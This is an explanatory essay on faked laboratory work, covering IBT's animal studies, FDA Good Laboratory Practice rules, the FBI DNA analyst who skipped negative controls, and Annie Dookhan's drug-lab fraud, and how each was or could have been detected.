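Until the mid-1970s, the FDA generally assumed that the studies it received were scientifically sound. It read the reports and judged the methods they described, but rarely looked at the work itself. Its acting commissioner, Sherwin Gardner, explained this at a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977).

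FDA inspectors visited IBT in April 1976 about two other products. For one, they found that IBT had sent its pathologist only a small fraction of the tumours that staff had noted when dissecting the animals. For the other, an antibacterial soap ingredient called TCC, IBT and its client Monsanto refused to show the inspectors the records. In June, the FDA pathologist Adrian Gross and a colleague, Manfred Hein, went to IBT to examine the naproxen study. The FDA had approved naproxen only three months earlier, and the study was the drug's only long-term test for cancer.

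Schneider dates this visit to April and says that Gross became suspicious because none of the rats had developed cancer, although old laboratory rats normally do. The FDA's memoranda don't quite support that account, because IBT's report included a table of tumours, at least one of them cancerous. Gross may have meant that there were suspiciously few, but the decisive evidence came from comparing the report with the laboratory's records.

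| IBT's naproxen report | IBT's own records |
|---|---|
| Average weights for each of the first 13 weeks | No surviving weight records for the first eight weeks |
| Untreated males averaged 364 grams at nine weeks | They averaged 429 grams |
| Blood results for rats that survived to the end | No laboratory records of any blood test |
| Findings such as pneumonia in individual dead rats | Notes that some of these rats were too decomposed and a technician had destroyed them |
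| No pituitary tumours among the survivors | Notes of pituitary tumours in five untreated survivors |

IBT should have weighed the rats about 100 times, but it could produce records of only 32 weighings. Some of the missing records may have existed once. The surviving ones contradicted each other. One rat was listed as dead in October 1970, but the records show it being weighed in February 1971 and 12 more times after that. Another was listed as too decomposed to examine in March 1971, then listed as dead again in August, with its body in better condition and a tumour the size of a large pea.

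Fraud does not explain all of this. Gross and Hein thought that IBT had failed to mark the rats clearly and had put some back in the wrong cages. When they asked about a rat with two death dates 14 months apart, James Plank, who supervised the rat studies, suggested that another rat had been given its number, but he could not show them any written record of the change.

Gross and Hein concluded that someone who read only the report would not have seen any of the problems with the weights, because the report gave group averages without any measure of how much individual rats varied. An average can look normal even if it includes dead rats or rats from the wrong group. The inspectors, who had the records, noticed serious faults within half a day, though a full analysis took several weeks.

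Reviewers could sometimes tell from the reports alone that something was wrong. IBT issued two reports on TCC, one after a year and one after two. The first described 480 rats in individual cages. The second described 280 in individual cages, 200 housed five to a cage, and an unspecified number of others. The two reports also gave almost completely different death counts for the same first year. A reviewer could not tell from the reports which version, if either, was true. An FDA scientist checked one group against the pathology sheets and found that neither version was true.

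### Earlier chances to catch it

Syntex staff visited IBT once before the naproxen study and once during it, but they looked at the facilities and the animals rather than the raw data. When the report arrived, Syntex's director of toxicology, Robert Hill, marked its errors and gaps in red and sent it back, warning IBT that regulators in four countries would reject it. IBT sent a revised version, which Hill believed involved no new laboratory work. Syntex sent this version to the FDA in March 1972. Because Hill had asked for a corrected report instead of the records, his review helped IBT produce a more convincing report.

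A Canadian regulator asked for more detailed data on the Chemagro mice. According to Schneider, Smith then spent most of his time for four or five months creating a list of individual deaths that matched the false table. The Canadians accepted it. Gross was more successful partly because he asked for the original records in person at the laboratory, which gave IBT much less time to invent them.

### How many studies were invalid

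Government scientists in several countries spent years auditing IBT's studies. Schneider reports that manufacturers had used more than 10,000 of the studies to register products in the United States, and that the auditors considered nearly 2,000 of these primary research. The audits found most of them invalid.

Common Dreams' *“Poison Papers” Snapshot* (2017), an opinion article, quotes the transcript of a meeting at which the EPA accepted that over 80% of IBT's test results were invalid. One official had called some of the studies satisfactory, but an EPA consultant said few were free of discrepancies, errors and omissions. The 80% does not measure how often IBT drylabbed, since a study could also be invalid because staff had confused the animals or because nobody could find the records.

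An invalid study does not show that a product is dangerous. The FDA tried to withdraw naproxen because Syntex's application contained untrue statements, but told the Senate that it was not alleging that the drug caused cancer. The agency had to offer Syntex a hearing before it could withdraw the drug, so naproxen stayed on sale. Syntex repeated the rat study, and naproxen is still a common painkiller.

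Some of IBT's studies could no longer be checked against the original measurements. Gross warned in January 1977 that the company might destroy evidence, and federal agents later said it had shredded much of the raw data on the weedkiller 2,4-D.

In 1981, a federal grand jury indicted Wright, Plank, toxicology manager Moreno Keplinger, and IBT's former president, Joseph Calandra. The charges included understating the deaths in the TCC study. The trial judge noted in *United States v. Keplinger* (Nordberg, 1983) that the case involved a large amount of circumstantial evidence from documents. The jury convicted Wright, Plank, and Keplinger of fraud in 1983. Calandra became ill during the trial, and the court declared a mistrial in his case.

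### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

The FDA proposed its Good Laboratory Practice rules in November 1976, and they took effect in 1979 as 21 CFR Part 58. They cover animal safety studies and other laboratory tests done before or alongside human trials. The EPA (1983) adopted rules consistent with the FDA's for pesticides and toxic substances after learning of the allegations against IBT.

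The FDA also tested its proposal on about 40 laboratories. Of the first 12 inspection reports, nine required no action and three identified problems the laboratories had to correct. IBT was evidently not typical, but the FDA could not have known this from the reports laboratories had been sending it.

The rules define raw data as the original records of a study, or exact copies, needed to reconstruct and evaluate its report. Staff must write down observations promptly, in ink, and date and initial each entry. If they correct an entry, they must leave the original legible and give a reason. Automated systems have equivalent requirements. IBT's staff had seldom signed or dated anything, and there were two versions of its log of dead rats, with changes that Plank could not explain.

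These requirements make inventing a result much more work. The naproxen study began with 160 rats in eight groups. IBT needed only eight averages to fake one week's weights in the report. To fake the raw data as well, it would have needed a weight for every living rat each week, or up to about 15,000 weights over the whole study. Each would have had to fit the rat's earlier weights and its date of death, and carry the initials of someone who could have been there. Smith's months of work for the Canadian regulator suggest that this is possible but expensive, so a laboratory that fakes results to save money has less reason to do it.

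The rules also require staff to identify individual animals in long studies and to test whether the feed contains the right amount of the chemical. IBT had never analysed the feed in the naproxen study, so even if every weight had been genuine, the FDA could not have been sure how much naproxen the rats had eaten.

**Retention.** A laboratory must keep the raw data for whichever of these periods is shortest:

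- two years after the FDA approves the application that the study supported, although this option does not apply to studies supporting applications to begin human trials;
- five years after the FDA receives the results in support of an application;
- two years after the study ends, if nobody submits it to the FDA.

These periods prevent a laboratory from shredding its records as soon as it issues the report, but they are short for a product that may be on sale for decades. The FDA received the naproxen results in March 1972. If the five-year rule had applied, IBT could have discarded the records in March 1977, nine months after Gross and Hein examined them. The EPA's pesticide rules are stricter and generally require records to be kept for as long as the manufacturer holds the registration.

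Each study must have a **study director**, one named scientist who is responsible for how staff conduct, record and report it, and who signs the final report. At IBT, responsibility was hard to trace. When Gross and Hein asked who had prepared the false tables of weights, Plank said it had probably been some technician. A study director would be responsible for the tables no matter who prepared them. But the rule mainly deters people who fear being held responsible, and it would not have stopped Wright from inventing numbers if he had been the director.

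The rules require a quality assurance unit, independent of the people working on the study, to inspect the work while it is under way. The unit must keep a signed record of each inspection, check that the final report matches the raw data, and attach a statement listing the dates of its inspections. An inspector who visits during the study can see whether anyone is weighing the rats, which a later audit cannot do.

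The unit must also keep a master list of the laboratory's studies. The FDA had spent months trying to get such a list from IBT but had no legal power to demand one. IBT agreed to a procedure for supplying it only after Senator Edward Kennedy offered to issue a subpoena. The FDA can now inspect the list, and the agency will not consider a study from a laboratory that refuses an inspection. Under these rules, IBT and Monsanto could not have withheld the TCC records and still used the study.

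The unit's main weakness is that its members usually work for the laboratory they are checking. The FDA also agreed not to routinely inspect the unit's findings, so that members could criticise colleagues frankly. The agency can see who inspected a study, when, and which part they looked at, but it has to rely on the laboratory to act on what they found.

### Later failures: Able, Cetero and Jiangsu Kerbio

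Able Laboratories, a New Jersey generic drug maker, passed FDA inspections before 2005. It tested its own products under the FDA's manufacturing rules, which are separate from Good Laboratory Practice but also require laboratories to keep complete test records. In 2005, inspectors examined its electronic records and found that analysts had turned failing results into passing ones, for example by changing the recorded weights of samples. Able stopped production and recalled all its drugs.

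This was mostly falsification, since the analysts had run tests and disliked the results. The evidence was in the company's computers, but keeping raw data offers little protection if nobody reads them. Printouts were a particular problem because a printed result may look like raw data even when the analyst has printed only the last of several attempts. To find the other attempts, an inspector has to open the electronic file and its history of changes.

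Cetero Research tested blood samples from people in drug trials, so its work also fell outside Part 58. In 2011, the FDA announced that it had found about 1,900 instances between 2005 and 2009 in which records listed technicians as doing laboratory work when they were not in the building. It told drug companies they might have to repeat or confirm studies that relied on Cetero.

Attendance records are useful evidence because they are kept for another purpose. A technician who writes a false time in a laboratory notebook may not think about the payroll or door-lock records, and usually can't edit them. Smith used the same method when he checked IBT's staff time records for the missing blood tests. Comparing the records requires no scientific expertise, and an auditor can check thousands of entries at once.

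A technician's absence on the recorded date proves only that the entry is false. Someone else may have processed the sample, or the same technician may have done it on another day. To establish drylabbing, an investigator also has to look for traces the work would have left, such as an instrument file or a used sample. Attendance records help even less when the technician was at work but did not do the test.

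The FDA's recent warning letter to Jiangsu Kerbio, a Chinese testing company, describes quality assurance staff who certified that they had carried out audits for which there was no record. This resembles drylabbing, but it involves audits rather than tests. Readers rely on the certificate as evidence that someone independent has checked the study, and it is as easy to write as an invented test result.

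Part 58 requires a signed record of every inspection, so a certificate without one is unsupported, although the missing record does not prove that the audit never took place. The FDA can check for this without seeing the auditors' confidential findings by asking for the inspection's date, the part of the study inspected and the inspector's name. It can then compare those details with the study's timetable and the attendance records, as it would for a technician's work.

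## The FBI DNA unit: negative controls that were signed for and never properly run

Between 2000 and 2002, Jacqueline Blake, a biologist at the FBI Laboratory, signed for contamination checks that she had not completed. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, in *The FBI DNA Laboratory* (2004), found that she did this in 90 of the 92 cases in which she detected DNA. The laboratory had the raw data from every run, which plainly showed the omission, but its rules did not require her supervisors to look at the data.

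### Why a DNA test needs a negative control

Forensic analysts identify people by counting short repeated sequences at particular places in the genome. The American system used 13 places. A stain from a crime scene may contain very little DNA, so Blake's unit copied it before measuring it:

1. The biologist extracts the DNA from the stain.
2. The biologist measures how much DNA there is.
3. A machine copies the relevant stretches millions of times, a process called the polymerase chain reaction, or PCR. Primers, short pieces of DNA with fluorescent labels, mark where the copying starts and stops.
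4. A second instrument sorts the copied fragments by length, and a laser detects their labels.

PCR copies any DNA in the tube, including traces from the biologist or from another sample. If a suspect's blood sample contaminates the crime-scene evidence, the laboratory may report a match that the contamination caused.

The laboratory checks for this with a negative control, a tube that contains the copying chemicals but no evidence. The FBI also used a "reagent blank", which contains the chemicals from every step and can reveal contamination from before the copying began. Blake mishandled both in the same way, and the Inspector General generally calls both negative controls.

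### The step Blake left out

Blake prepared the controls correctly and copied them along with the evidence. Just before the instrument analyses the samples, the biologist sets out a new tube for each sample and control. Each tube gets water, an "internal size standard" (a set of DNA fragments of known lengths that serves as a ruler) and a little of the copied material. Blake added the copied material to the evidence tubes but not to the control tubes, so the instrument analysed controls that held only water and the size standard.

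Blake then initialled the injection list, which records the order in which the instrument analyses the tubes. Staff understood initials to mean that the work described was complete and accurate. In a sworn statement, Blake said she knew that she was misrepresenting the controls and that the examiner responsible for the case would rely on the list.

Blake tested the evidence but, in the strict sense, drylabbed the controls. Her controls had genuine instrument files with the right names and dates, unlike Industrial Bio-Test's invented blood results, so an auditor who checked only that a file existed would have found one.

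She told investigators she wanted her cases to run smoothly and not show contamination. Some colleagues suspected she lacked confidence in the PCR method, which is far more sensitive to contamination than the one she had used before. Saving effort doesn't explain what she did, because she had already done nearly all the work on each control.

### Why "No Size Data" could mean two things

The instrument's software offered two views of each run. GeneScan showed the raw data, meaning everything the laser had detected. Genotyper showed a filtered version that was easier to interpret, and displayed "No Size Data" when it found no DNA peaks to measure.

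| What happened to the control | Genotyper summary | GeneScan raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded, and clean | "No Size Data" | Ruler peaks and primer peaks |
| Loaded, and contaminated | Peaks from the stray DNA | Ruler peaks, primer peaks and peaks from the stray DNA |
| Never loaded | "No Size Data" | Ruler peaks only |

The copying step leaves some primers unused, and their labels produce peaks in the raw data even when the control is clean. These peaks show that material from the copying step reached the tube. The Inspector General printed the raw data from a proper control beside that from a control without this material, and a layperson can easily see the difference.

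In each team in Blake's unit, the PCR biologist ran the tests and reviewed the raw data, and the examiner wrote the report and testified in court. The examiner reviewed only the Genotyper version of the controls, so Blake, as the biologist, was the only person assigned to review the data that would show her omission. She told investigators she knew that nobody routinely checked the raw data.

A second examiner then reviewed every case file and drew independent conclusions, and the unit chief checked that the file was in order. These reviews could catch an examiner who misread a profile but not Blake, because the file contained the same Genotyper printouts and initialled lists that the first examiner had seen.

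### Tests, audits and a spotless record

Blake first left out the controls during her training, on 18 February 2000, in the eighth of ten practice cases. She left them out again in her qualifying test six days later and in her proficiency test on 14 March. Nobody noticed, and she began working on real cases.

These were open tests, in which one would expect an analyst to be especially careful. The Inspector General suggested that Blake may have been experimenting to see whether anyone would notice. If someone had, she could have blamed the difficulty of learning a complex procedure.

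Making the tests blind would probably not have exposed Blake. There is no sign that her answers were wrong, so someone would also have had to examine how she reached them. The Inspector General concluded that examining her tests or first few cases this way would probably have exposed her by the summer of 2000.

The unit was also accredited, and both internal and external auditors gave it clean reports. The Inspector General's auditors missed the problem too. In April 2002, before they knew about Blake, they randomly sampled 142 of the 1,693 DNA profiles the unit had submitted to the national database. They compared each profile with the examiner's worksheets and checked that the file documented the required steps. They found no deviations, although one of the files came from a case in which Blake had skipped the controls. A larger sample would not have helped, because the unit did not put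 GeneScan data in its case files.

The FBI later argued that its controls were adequate because the laboratory had passed its inspections. The Inspector General replied that the laboratory needed further measures because Blake had avoided detection while it was passing those inspections.

The unit's contamination log might have raised suspicion even if nobody looked at the raw data. Biologists entered contamination incidents in it, and Blake entered none in two years. Her colleagues saw nothing odd in this because, they said, they had found it inconceivable that a fellow employee would skip the controls.

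How odd a clean record should have seemed depends on how often a properly run control shows contamination. If contamination shows up in 1% of cases, a biologist who runs every control has about a 40% chance of completing 90 cases without an incident. At 5%, that chance falls to about 1%. A very careful biologist could also have a clean record, so it would justify examining the raw data but would not prove misconduct.

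Blake's history made it less likely that exceptional care explained her results. In 1994, her supervisors rated her work unsatisfactory, citing false positives in proficiency testing and inaccurate documentation. She improved and later received excellent ratings for her work with the older DNA method. But when she applied to learn PCR, an examiner who had trained her advised the unit chief against it. Managers accepted her anyway. This eased a staff shortage, because hiring a PCR biologist from outside could take up to two years. Alan Giusti, the examiner she worked with most, did not know about her earlier problems.

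### A colleague's glance at the screen

On Friday 5 April 2002, a senior biologist who had taught Blake the PCR method was waiting for her own instrument to produce data when she happened to glance at Blake's and noticed that the primer peaks were missing from a control.

A single missing set of peaks could have been a mistake, and the biologist expected Blake to say so. Instead, Blake casually told her the display was not a problem. This made her more curious, and on Monday she opened the raw data for several of Blake's finished cases and found that the controls were missing there too. She called the unit chief, Richard Guerrieri, at home that evening.

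The next day Giusti checked more files and found the same thing. Blake told the two men that she had followed all the required steps but might have made a few mistakes. Guerrieri then had examiners check ten active cases from each PCR biologist in the unit. Only Blake's lacked properly run controls.

The laboratory could trace the problem this quickly because it had kept its electronic raw data, as the FDA's rules require of laboratories that do animal safety tests. With only the case files, it could have confirmed what the biologist saw on the screen that Friday but not how long the problem had been going on.

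Dwight Adams, the laboratory's director, presented the discovery as a success for quality assurance. Fox News' *FBI labs face new questions* quotes him on the problems with Blake and another employee: "These weren't fortuitous catches; they were on purpose." The Inspector General called the discovery inadvertent, and the sequence of events supports that description, since no procedure had sent the biologist to look at Blake's screen. The Inspector General did credit Guerrieri and his staff with following up promptly.

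Blake resigned in June 2002 and admitted the omissions to investigators in July. In May 2004, she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour charge of making false statements in her laboratory reports. According to the Department of Justice, she faced a maximum of one year in prison and a $100,000 fine.

### Correct profiles from invalid work

By February 2004, the laboratory had retested the evidence in 27 of the 90 cases, and every retest had confirmed Blake's profile. Leaving out a negative control does not change the result for the evidence or favour either a match or an exclusion. The Inspector General therefore found no basis for concluding that Blake meant to incriminate or clear anyone.

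The laboratory still had to treat the original results as scientifically invalid. A DNA report claims that the profile came from the evidence, and an examiner needs the negative control to rule out contamination in the laboratory. An examiner who relied on Blake's work in 2001 could not rule it out. Only the later retests, which supplied the evidence that the first tests lacked, showed that the profiles were right.

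The laboratory also could not assume that the other 63 profiles were correct. If three of the 90 had been wrong, a random sample of 27 would have missed all three about a third of the time. The 27 were not a random sample, because some retests had to wait for police or other agencies to send their evidence back.

The laboratory had first tried finishing Blake's controls, which was less work than full retesting. This revealed DNA contamination in some samples, and other analyses lacked a measurement of how much DNA was present. Guerrieri decided that only full retesting would produce results fit for use in court.

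Contamination in a control is consistent with the correct profiles, because evidence usually contains much more DNA than the contaminant and masks it. But a very small sample has less DNA to mask the contaminant, so contamination could have been a problem in some cases even if it was harmless in most.

In several cases, Blake's testing had used up the DNA, so nobody could repeat the tests. The laboratory also had to remove 29 of her profiles from the national database. By March 2004 it had restored only nine, so a new sample from someone whose profile was still missing might go unmatched. Guerrieri estimated that he spent more than half his working time on the case in the year after the discovery.

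A DNA result can be too poorly supported for a laboratory to issue, yet not important enough to the case for a court to overturn the conviction. In New Jersey, defendants in a civil rights prosecution sought a new trial because Blake had produced DNA evidence used against them. The judge refused, finding that the evidence did not undermine confidence in the verdict. By 2004, no defendant had won a reversal because of her omissions.

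### The letters that left out the reason

The FBI then had to tell police and prosecutors that they could not rely on Blake's results. Its first letters, in June 2002, said that "some of the control samples were not processed to completion". This was true, but it could also have described an equipment failure. The letters did not mention that an employee had repeatedly skipped the controls and signed for them.

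FBI lawyers later argued that the cause made no difference, because the letters only had to warn people against using the results. The Inspector General disagreed. U.S. prosecutors must disclose evidence that a defendant could use to challenge a witness's credibility, and a biologist's systematic violation of the rules is much more useful for that than an equipment fault. In November, the FBI began sending letters that described what Blake had done. But by February 2004, the agencies that had submitted evidence in 42 of the 90 cases still had no written notice that she had mishandled it.

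### The new review rule and the Inspector General's recommendations

On 15 April 2002, a week after the biologist's telephone call, Guerrieri changed the review policy. Case files now had to include printed raw data for every sample with a negative result. The reporting examiner had to review the printouts, and a second examiner had to confirm the review.

This rule would have exposed Blake in her first case. It is less effective against someone who knows about it. For example, a biologist could load material from one clean control into several tubes, and each would show primer peaks. But that would take as much work as loading the right controls, so it would tempt only someone determined to hide contamination.

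The Inspector General thought the laboratory had concentrated too much on finding another employee who avoided negative controls, and not enough on other ways to break the rules unnoticed. With help from three outside DNA scientists, the Inspector General's staff reviewed 172 sections of the unit's manuals and found 31 that were significantly vulnerable to accidental or deliberate violations. They found no other misconduct, though they did not check case files for it. Their recommendations included the following:

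- The unit should write the new raw-data rule into its manuals, four sections of which had not yet caught up with it.
- Reviewers should have a checklist, so that they notice when something is missing from a file.
- The manuals should explain what examiners and biologists each have to review, and when a bad control invalidates a whole run.
- Staff should document each test as they do it, because someone writing from memory may record what the rules required instead of what happened.
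- If a violation invalidates results and a new report will take more than 180 days, the laboratory should tell whoever submitted the evidence within 90 days of learning of the violation.
- The laboratory should review a sample of Blake's work from before she became a PCR biologist.

The FBI had resisted the last of these. It had examined only Blake's two years of PCR work, out of a career of nearly 14 years, and argued that its quality controls would have detected any earlier misconduct. The Inspector General pointed out that the FBI's PCR controls had not detected her misconduct.

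### When "passed" looks the same as "not run"

A reader of the Genotyper summary could detect a contaminated control but could not confirm that a clean one had been run. A result is evidence that a test took place only if it would probably have looked different without the test. Suppose that 5% of properly loaded controls show contamination. "No Size Data" then appears for 95% of loaded controls and 100% of empty ones, so seeing it should make a reader very slightly more suspicious that the control was never loaded.

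This weakness affects tests that pass when they detect nothing. The FBI also ran a positive control, which contains DNA with a known profile. If a biologist had left that DNA out, the summary alone would have revealed the omission, because the expected peaks would have been missing.

A negative result therefore needs a sign that only a completed test would produce. Primer peaks were such a sign. The laboratory's software could have checked for them and displayed a different message when they were absent, so that examiners would not have had to study the raw data.

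Software reports can have the same defect. "No errors found" may mean that a program checked 500 files, or that it was given the wrong folder and checked none. Including the number of files checked would distinguish the two, provided that the program counts them and the person or agent reporting the result cannot type in the number.

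## Two prolific analysts: Annie Dookhan in Massachusetts and Yvonne Woods in Colorado

Annie Dookhan tested suspected drugs for the police in Massachusetts, and Yvonne "Missy" Woods tested DNA for the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI). Like Jacqueline Blake at the FBI, both signed for work that their laboratories could have questioned using their own data. Both were also known for their high output. Colleagues became suspicious and told managers, who let both analysts keep working. Massachusetts' highest court later dismissed more than 21,000 convictions because of Dookhan, and Woods's misconduct affected more than 1,000 cases.

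### How two chemists tested each sample

Dookhan worked at the Hinton laboratory in Boston. The fullest account of her case is the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014). Most samples at the laboratory went through two chemists. The primary chemist weighed the sample and ran quick bench tests. In a colour test, the chemist adds a reagent that changes colour if a certain drug is present. In a microcrystalline test, the chemist mixes a speck of the sample with a solution and looks through a microscope for crystals of a characteristic shape. The primary chemist then wrote down what the drug seemed to be.

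Next, the primary chemist dissolved three to five milligrams of the sample in a small vial for the confirmatory chemist, who analysed it with a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. This instrument separates the substances in the vial and breaks each one into charged fragments. The pattern of fragments identifies the substance. The confirmatory chemist compared the output with that of a known drug. If the result did not match the bench tests, the vial went back to the primary chemist, who could do more tests or prepare a new vial.

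The instrument provided much better evidence than a colour change, and it left an electronic file. But the confirmatory chemist had to trust the primary chemist about where the vial's contents came from. In practice, some primary chemists also ran their own vials through the instrument. Marijuana needed only one chemist, who examined it under a microscope and did a colour test.

### What Dookhan admitted

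On 28 August 2012, Dookhan admitted to the State Police that she had been drylabbing. According to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Commonwealth v. Scott* (2014), she grouped similar-looking samples from different cases, tested a few, and reported results as if she had tested each one. She said she had done this for two or three years before she stopped testing in 2011. She also admitted turning negative samples into positive ones at least a few times.

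With powders such as cocaine and heroin, Dookhan probably made up mainly the bench test results, since her vials still went to the instrument. The Inspector General thought she might have skipped the microcrystalline tests to save time. Skipping bench tests could do harm even though the stronger instrument test still took place, because the laboratory relied on the two chemists' results to check each other. If Dookhan guessed that a powder was cocaine and filled its vial from the wrong bag, the instrument could confirm her guess without anyone having tested the right bag.

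When the second test, run on an instrument, did not match Dookhan's result and the vial came back to her, she sometimes altered its contents so that the next run would detect the drug she had reported. The Inspector General found no evidence that she had tampered with the original samples from the police, so retesting any that survived could still show what they contained.

She also falsified checks on the instrument. Before testing evidence, chemists ran a known mixture of cocaine and codeine to make sure the instrument could identify both. On four days in May 2011, the instrument found no drugs in the mixture. Dookhan recorded that it had found both, then signed the form again as the reviewer. Her director, Julianne Nassif, signed it too without looking at the instrument's output.

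### More than twice as many samples as anyone else

Dookhan's supervisors did not need to open any data to see that her output was extraordinary.

| Period | Samples tested by Dookhan | Samples tested by the next highest chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | 3,640 a year on average |
| 2005 | 8,777 | 3,640 a year on average |
| January to June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

These are her figures as a primary chemist. In 2010, she also spent 201.5 documented hours in court. If she worked 2,000 hours that year, she had about 17 minutes to weigh each sample, do the bench tests, prepare the vial and fill in the forms. Even 500 hours of unpaid overtime would have raised that to about 21 minutes.

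Such a calculation can be misleading if some samples take much less time than others. One of Dookhan's colleagues reported 595 samples in a month, but 525 were marijuana, which is quick to identify. Easy samples do not explain Dookhan's totals, because 420 of the 902 samples she reported in March 2004 were powders.

The change in Dookhan's output after June 2009 is harder to explain innocently than its level. That month, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Melendez-Diaz* that forensic chemists had to testify about their results in person. According to the Inspector General, output fell sharply across the laboratory as chemists spent more time in court. Dookhan's also fell, but it had recovered by December, and her 2010 total was 25% above her pace in the first half of 2009. Unusual ability might explain why she worked twice as fast as anyone else, but her output should not have risen after she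 lost a tenth of her working hours.

Dookhan's results alone would not have raised suspicion, because she reported about the same proportion of negatives as other chemists. But the laboratory's own inquiry, which the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts quotes, concluded in November 2012 that her high volumes "should have been a clear indication" that her work needed closer review.

The figures also cast some doubt on her confession. She admitted drylabbing from about 2008 or 2009, but in 2004 she was already reporting more than twice as many samples as anyone else. She may have started years earlier than she said, or she may have been genuinely fast at first.

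### The audit of January 2010

Dookhan reported 617 samples in December 2009. Her supervisor, Charles Salemi, considered 150 to 350 a month acceptable. Elisabeth O'Brien, who ran the evidence office, alerted him. Salemi thought Dookhan was rushing to please people, and suggested moving a senior chemist, Michael Lawler, into her room. Nassif refused and told Salemi and O'Brien to audit a month of Dookhan's paperwork instead.

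They went through Dookhan's forms for December, and two other chemists' forms so that she would not feel singled out. She had left the instrument's results off several forms. Salemi gave her a copy of the audit and told her to complete her paperwork. Like the drug company reviewer who sent Industrial Bio-Test's report back for correction, he asked for better documents without finding out whether the work they described had been done.

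The audit included a suspicious sample. On the form, Dookhan had recorded a positive preliminary result for cocaine in a trace of residue. The instrument's files contained three confirmatory runs. The first two showed no cocaine, and the third showed a very strong signal. The Inspector General calls the audit superficial because Salemi and O'Brien did not look at these files.

The files alone would not have proved tampering, because chemists had good reasons to repeat a run, such as a vial that was too weak. The Inspector General initially counted repeat runs for 8.4% of the samples that went through the instruments between 2002 and 2012. But a data audit would have given Salemi reason to ask what Dookhan had done to the vial between the second run and the third. He could also have compared how often each chemist's vials came back. One colleague, Daniel Renczkowski, had noticed that Dookhan's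 had come back more often than average since 2010.

The laboratory kept no log of returned vials, so the Inspector General's staff had to reconstruct the history from the instruments' electronic files. Prosecutors and defendants typically received only the printout that confirmed the final result, much as Able Laboratories' printouts could show only the last of several attempts.

Salemi also did a random audit each month, but it was little better at detecting drylabbing. He told chemists which samples he had chosen, then watched them repeat the bench tests. This showed whether a chemist could do the tests, which nobody doubted in Dookhan's case, and whether the original result was right. A correct result would therefore have passed even if she had never done the test. He checked 61 of the laboratory's 23,322 samples in 2009. If a fifth of the 61 were Dookhan's and one in 100 of her results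 was wrong, he had about an 11% chance of finding an error that year.

### Reagents and discarded slides

Lawler told Salemi and O'Brien that Dookhan could not possibly be doing all the analyses she reported. Salemi said he had already spoken to Nassif about her numbers and that Lawler should take any other concerns to Nassif. In the spring of 2011, Lawler began checking for himself.

A microcrystalline test for cocaine uses up reagent and leaves a used microscope slide. Lawler secretly monitored Dookhan's reagent levels and discarded slides to see whether they were consistent with the number of tests she claimed. The Inspector General does not say what Lawler found, so the case is not evidence of how well the method works in practice.

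But the reasoning behind it is sound. A chemist can write down a result in seconds, but the materials run down only if someone uses them. Like the attendance records in the Cetero case, they provide evidence that the analyst did not create to support a result. They also help show whether the original test took place, which a retest of the sample cannot do.

The method compares totals, so if a chemist claims 200 tests but has used only enough reagent for 50, an auditor can conclude that most of the tests were never run, but not which ones. Spills, repeated tests and shared bottles make the count less precise, and an analyst who knows about the check can pour reagent away. The method is therefore most useful for choosing whose work to examine more closely. That would have been enough in Dookhan's case, because she skipped far more than an occasional test.

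Lawler took his suspicions to the chemists' union. An official warned him against defaming a fellow member and said that "hearsay" could damage a young woman's career. Lawler was frightened and stopped raising the matter until after Dookhan was removed from most testing.

### Warnings with innocent explanations

Peter Piro, who supervised the instruments, told O'Brien and Salemi that he suspected Dookhan was not doing all the required analyses, and O'Brien assured him that she was. Renczkowski saw several dozen open, unnumbered vials on Dookhan's bench, although chemists were supposed to test one sample at a time. She told him they were in the same order as her forms. When he found the same sample number on more than one vial, she immediately changed the numbers and said she remembered the right ones. In the spring of 2011, Renczkowski and another chemist, Kate Corbett, each reported that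 Dookhan had forged their initials on documents for the instrument.

Salemi interpreted even a forgery as a sign that Dookhan was in a hurry. Managers believed she worked unpaid overtime, which seemed to explain her volume, and haste could explain the incomplete forms and mislabelled vials. Each explanation was plausible, but drylabbing would have accounted for most of these problems at once. A supervisor could have tested for it simply by sitting in her room for a week and counting the tests she ran.

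The people who received the complaints and had to judge Dookhan also depended on her work. She helped Salemi with his computer, entered data for O'Brien and collected quality records for Piro. The laboratory had no outside channel for a chemist who disagreed with them. GBH's *Report Dookhan sole bad actor in drug lab scandal* (2014) quotes the Inspector General, Glenn Cunha, as saying that supervisors told the chemists Dookhan's actions were not their concern.

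### Ninety samples taken from the safe

On 16 June 2011, evidence officer Shirley Sprague was entering drug findings into a database to print certificates. Dookhan's name should have appeared automatically as the chemist, but for several samples it did not. O'Brien looked into it and found that Dookhan had 90 samples the evidence office had never assigned to her.

On 20 June, O'Brien, Salemi and Nassif saw blank lines in the evidence logbook where an officer should have initialled the transfer. By the next day, someone had filled in the lines with the initials of an officer who had not been at work in the meantime. Dookhan neither admitted nor denied forging them, saying, "I can see why you would think that."

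The problem was hard to dismiss as haste because anyone could understand a blank in a logbook without knowing chemistry, and three managers had seen the blank before it was filled in. Sprague had not been checking Dookhan's tests. She found the problem only because the laboratory kept two records of who had each sample, and Dookhan had not altered both.

Managers still treated it as a record-keeping problem. Nassif assigned Dookhan to draft the laboratory's written procedures. She finished testing the samples she already had and signed quality checks until September, including audits of her own samples. She testified in court 32 more times. O'Brien and Nassif also knew that Dookhan had taken 30 other samples in May. Nassif assured the department's lawyer that the tests on them were sound, but nobody had checked. Dookhan had falsified the cocaine and codeine check for the instrument run that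 included four of the 30.

Dookhan resigned in March 2012, but her drylabbing came to light only after the State Police took over the laboratory on 1 July. Two days later, a senior chemist and a supervisor asked to speak privately to the State Police's head of forensic services and described shortcuts in Dookhan's testing, forged documents and a false résumé. Dookhan confessed eight weeks later, and the governor closed the laboratory. She eventually pleaded guilty to 27 charges, including perjury and tampering with evidence.

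### Correct results and dismissed convictions

An independent laboratory later retested 609 samples for the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, which reported the results in its *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016).

| Result of the retest | Samples |
|---|---|
| Same drug | 551 |
| Same drug, plus others | 34 |
| Same drug, but confirmed by only one method | 6 |
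| A different drug | 7 |
| No controlled drug | 11 |

Outright contradictions therefore made up 18 of the 609, or 3%. This is not Dookhan's error rate, because the samples came from all the laboratory's chemists and the Inspector General chose them for inconsistent results across repeated runs. Staff had already set aside 739 other samples after handheld scanner results matched the original findings. Some samples were years old, and at least one of the 11 without a controlled drug may have degraded.

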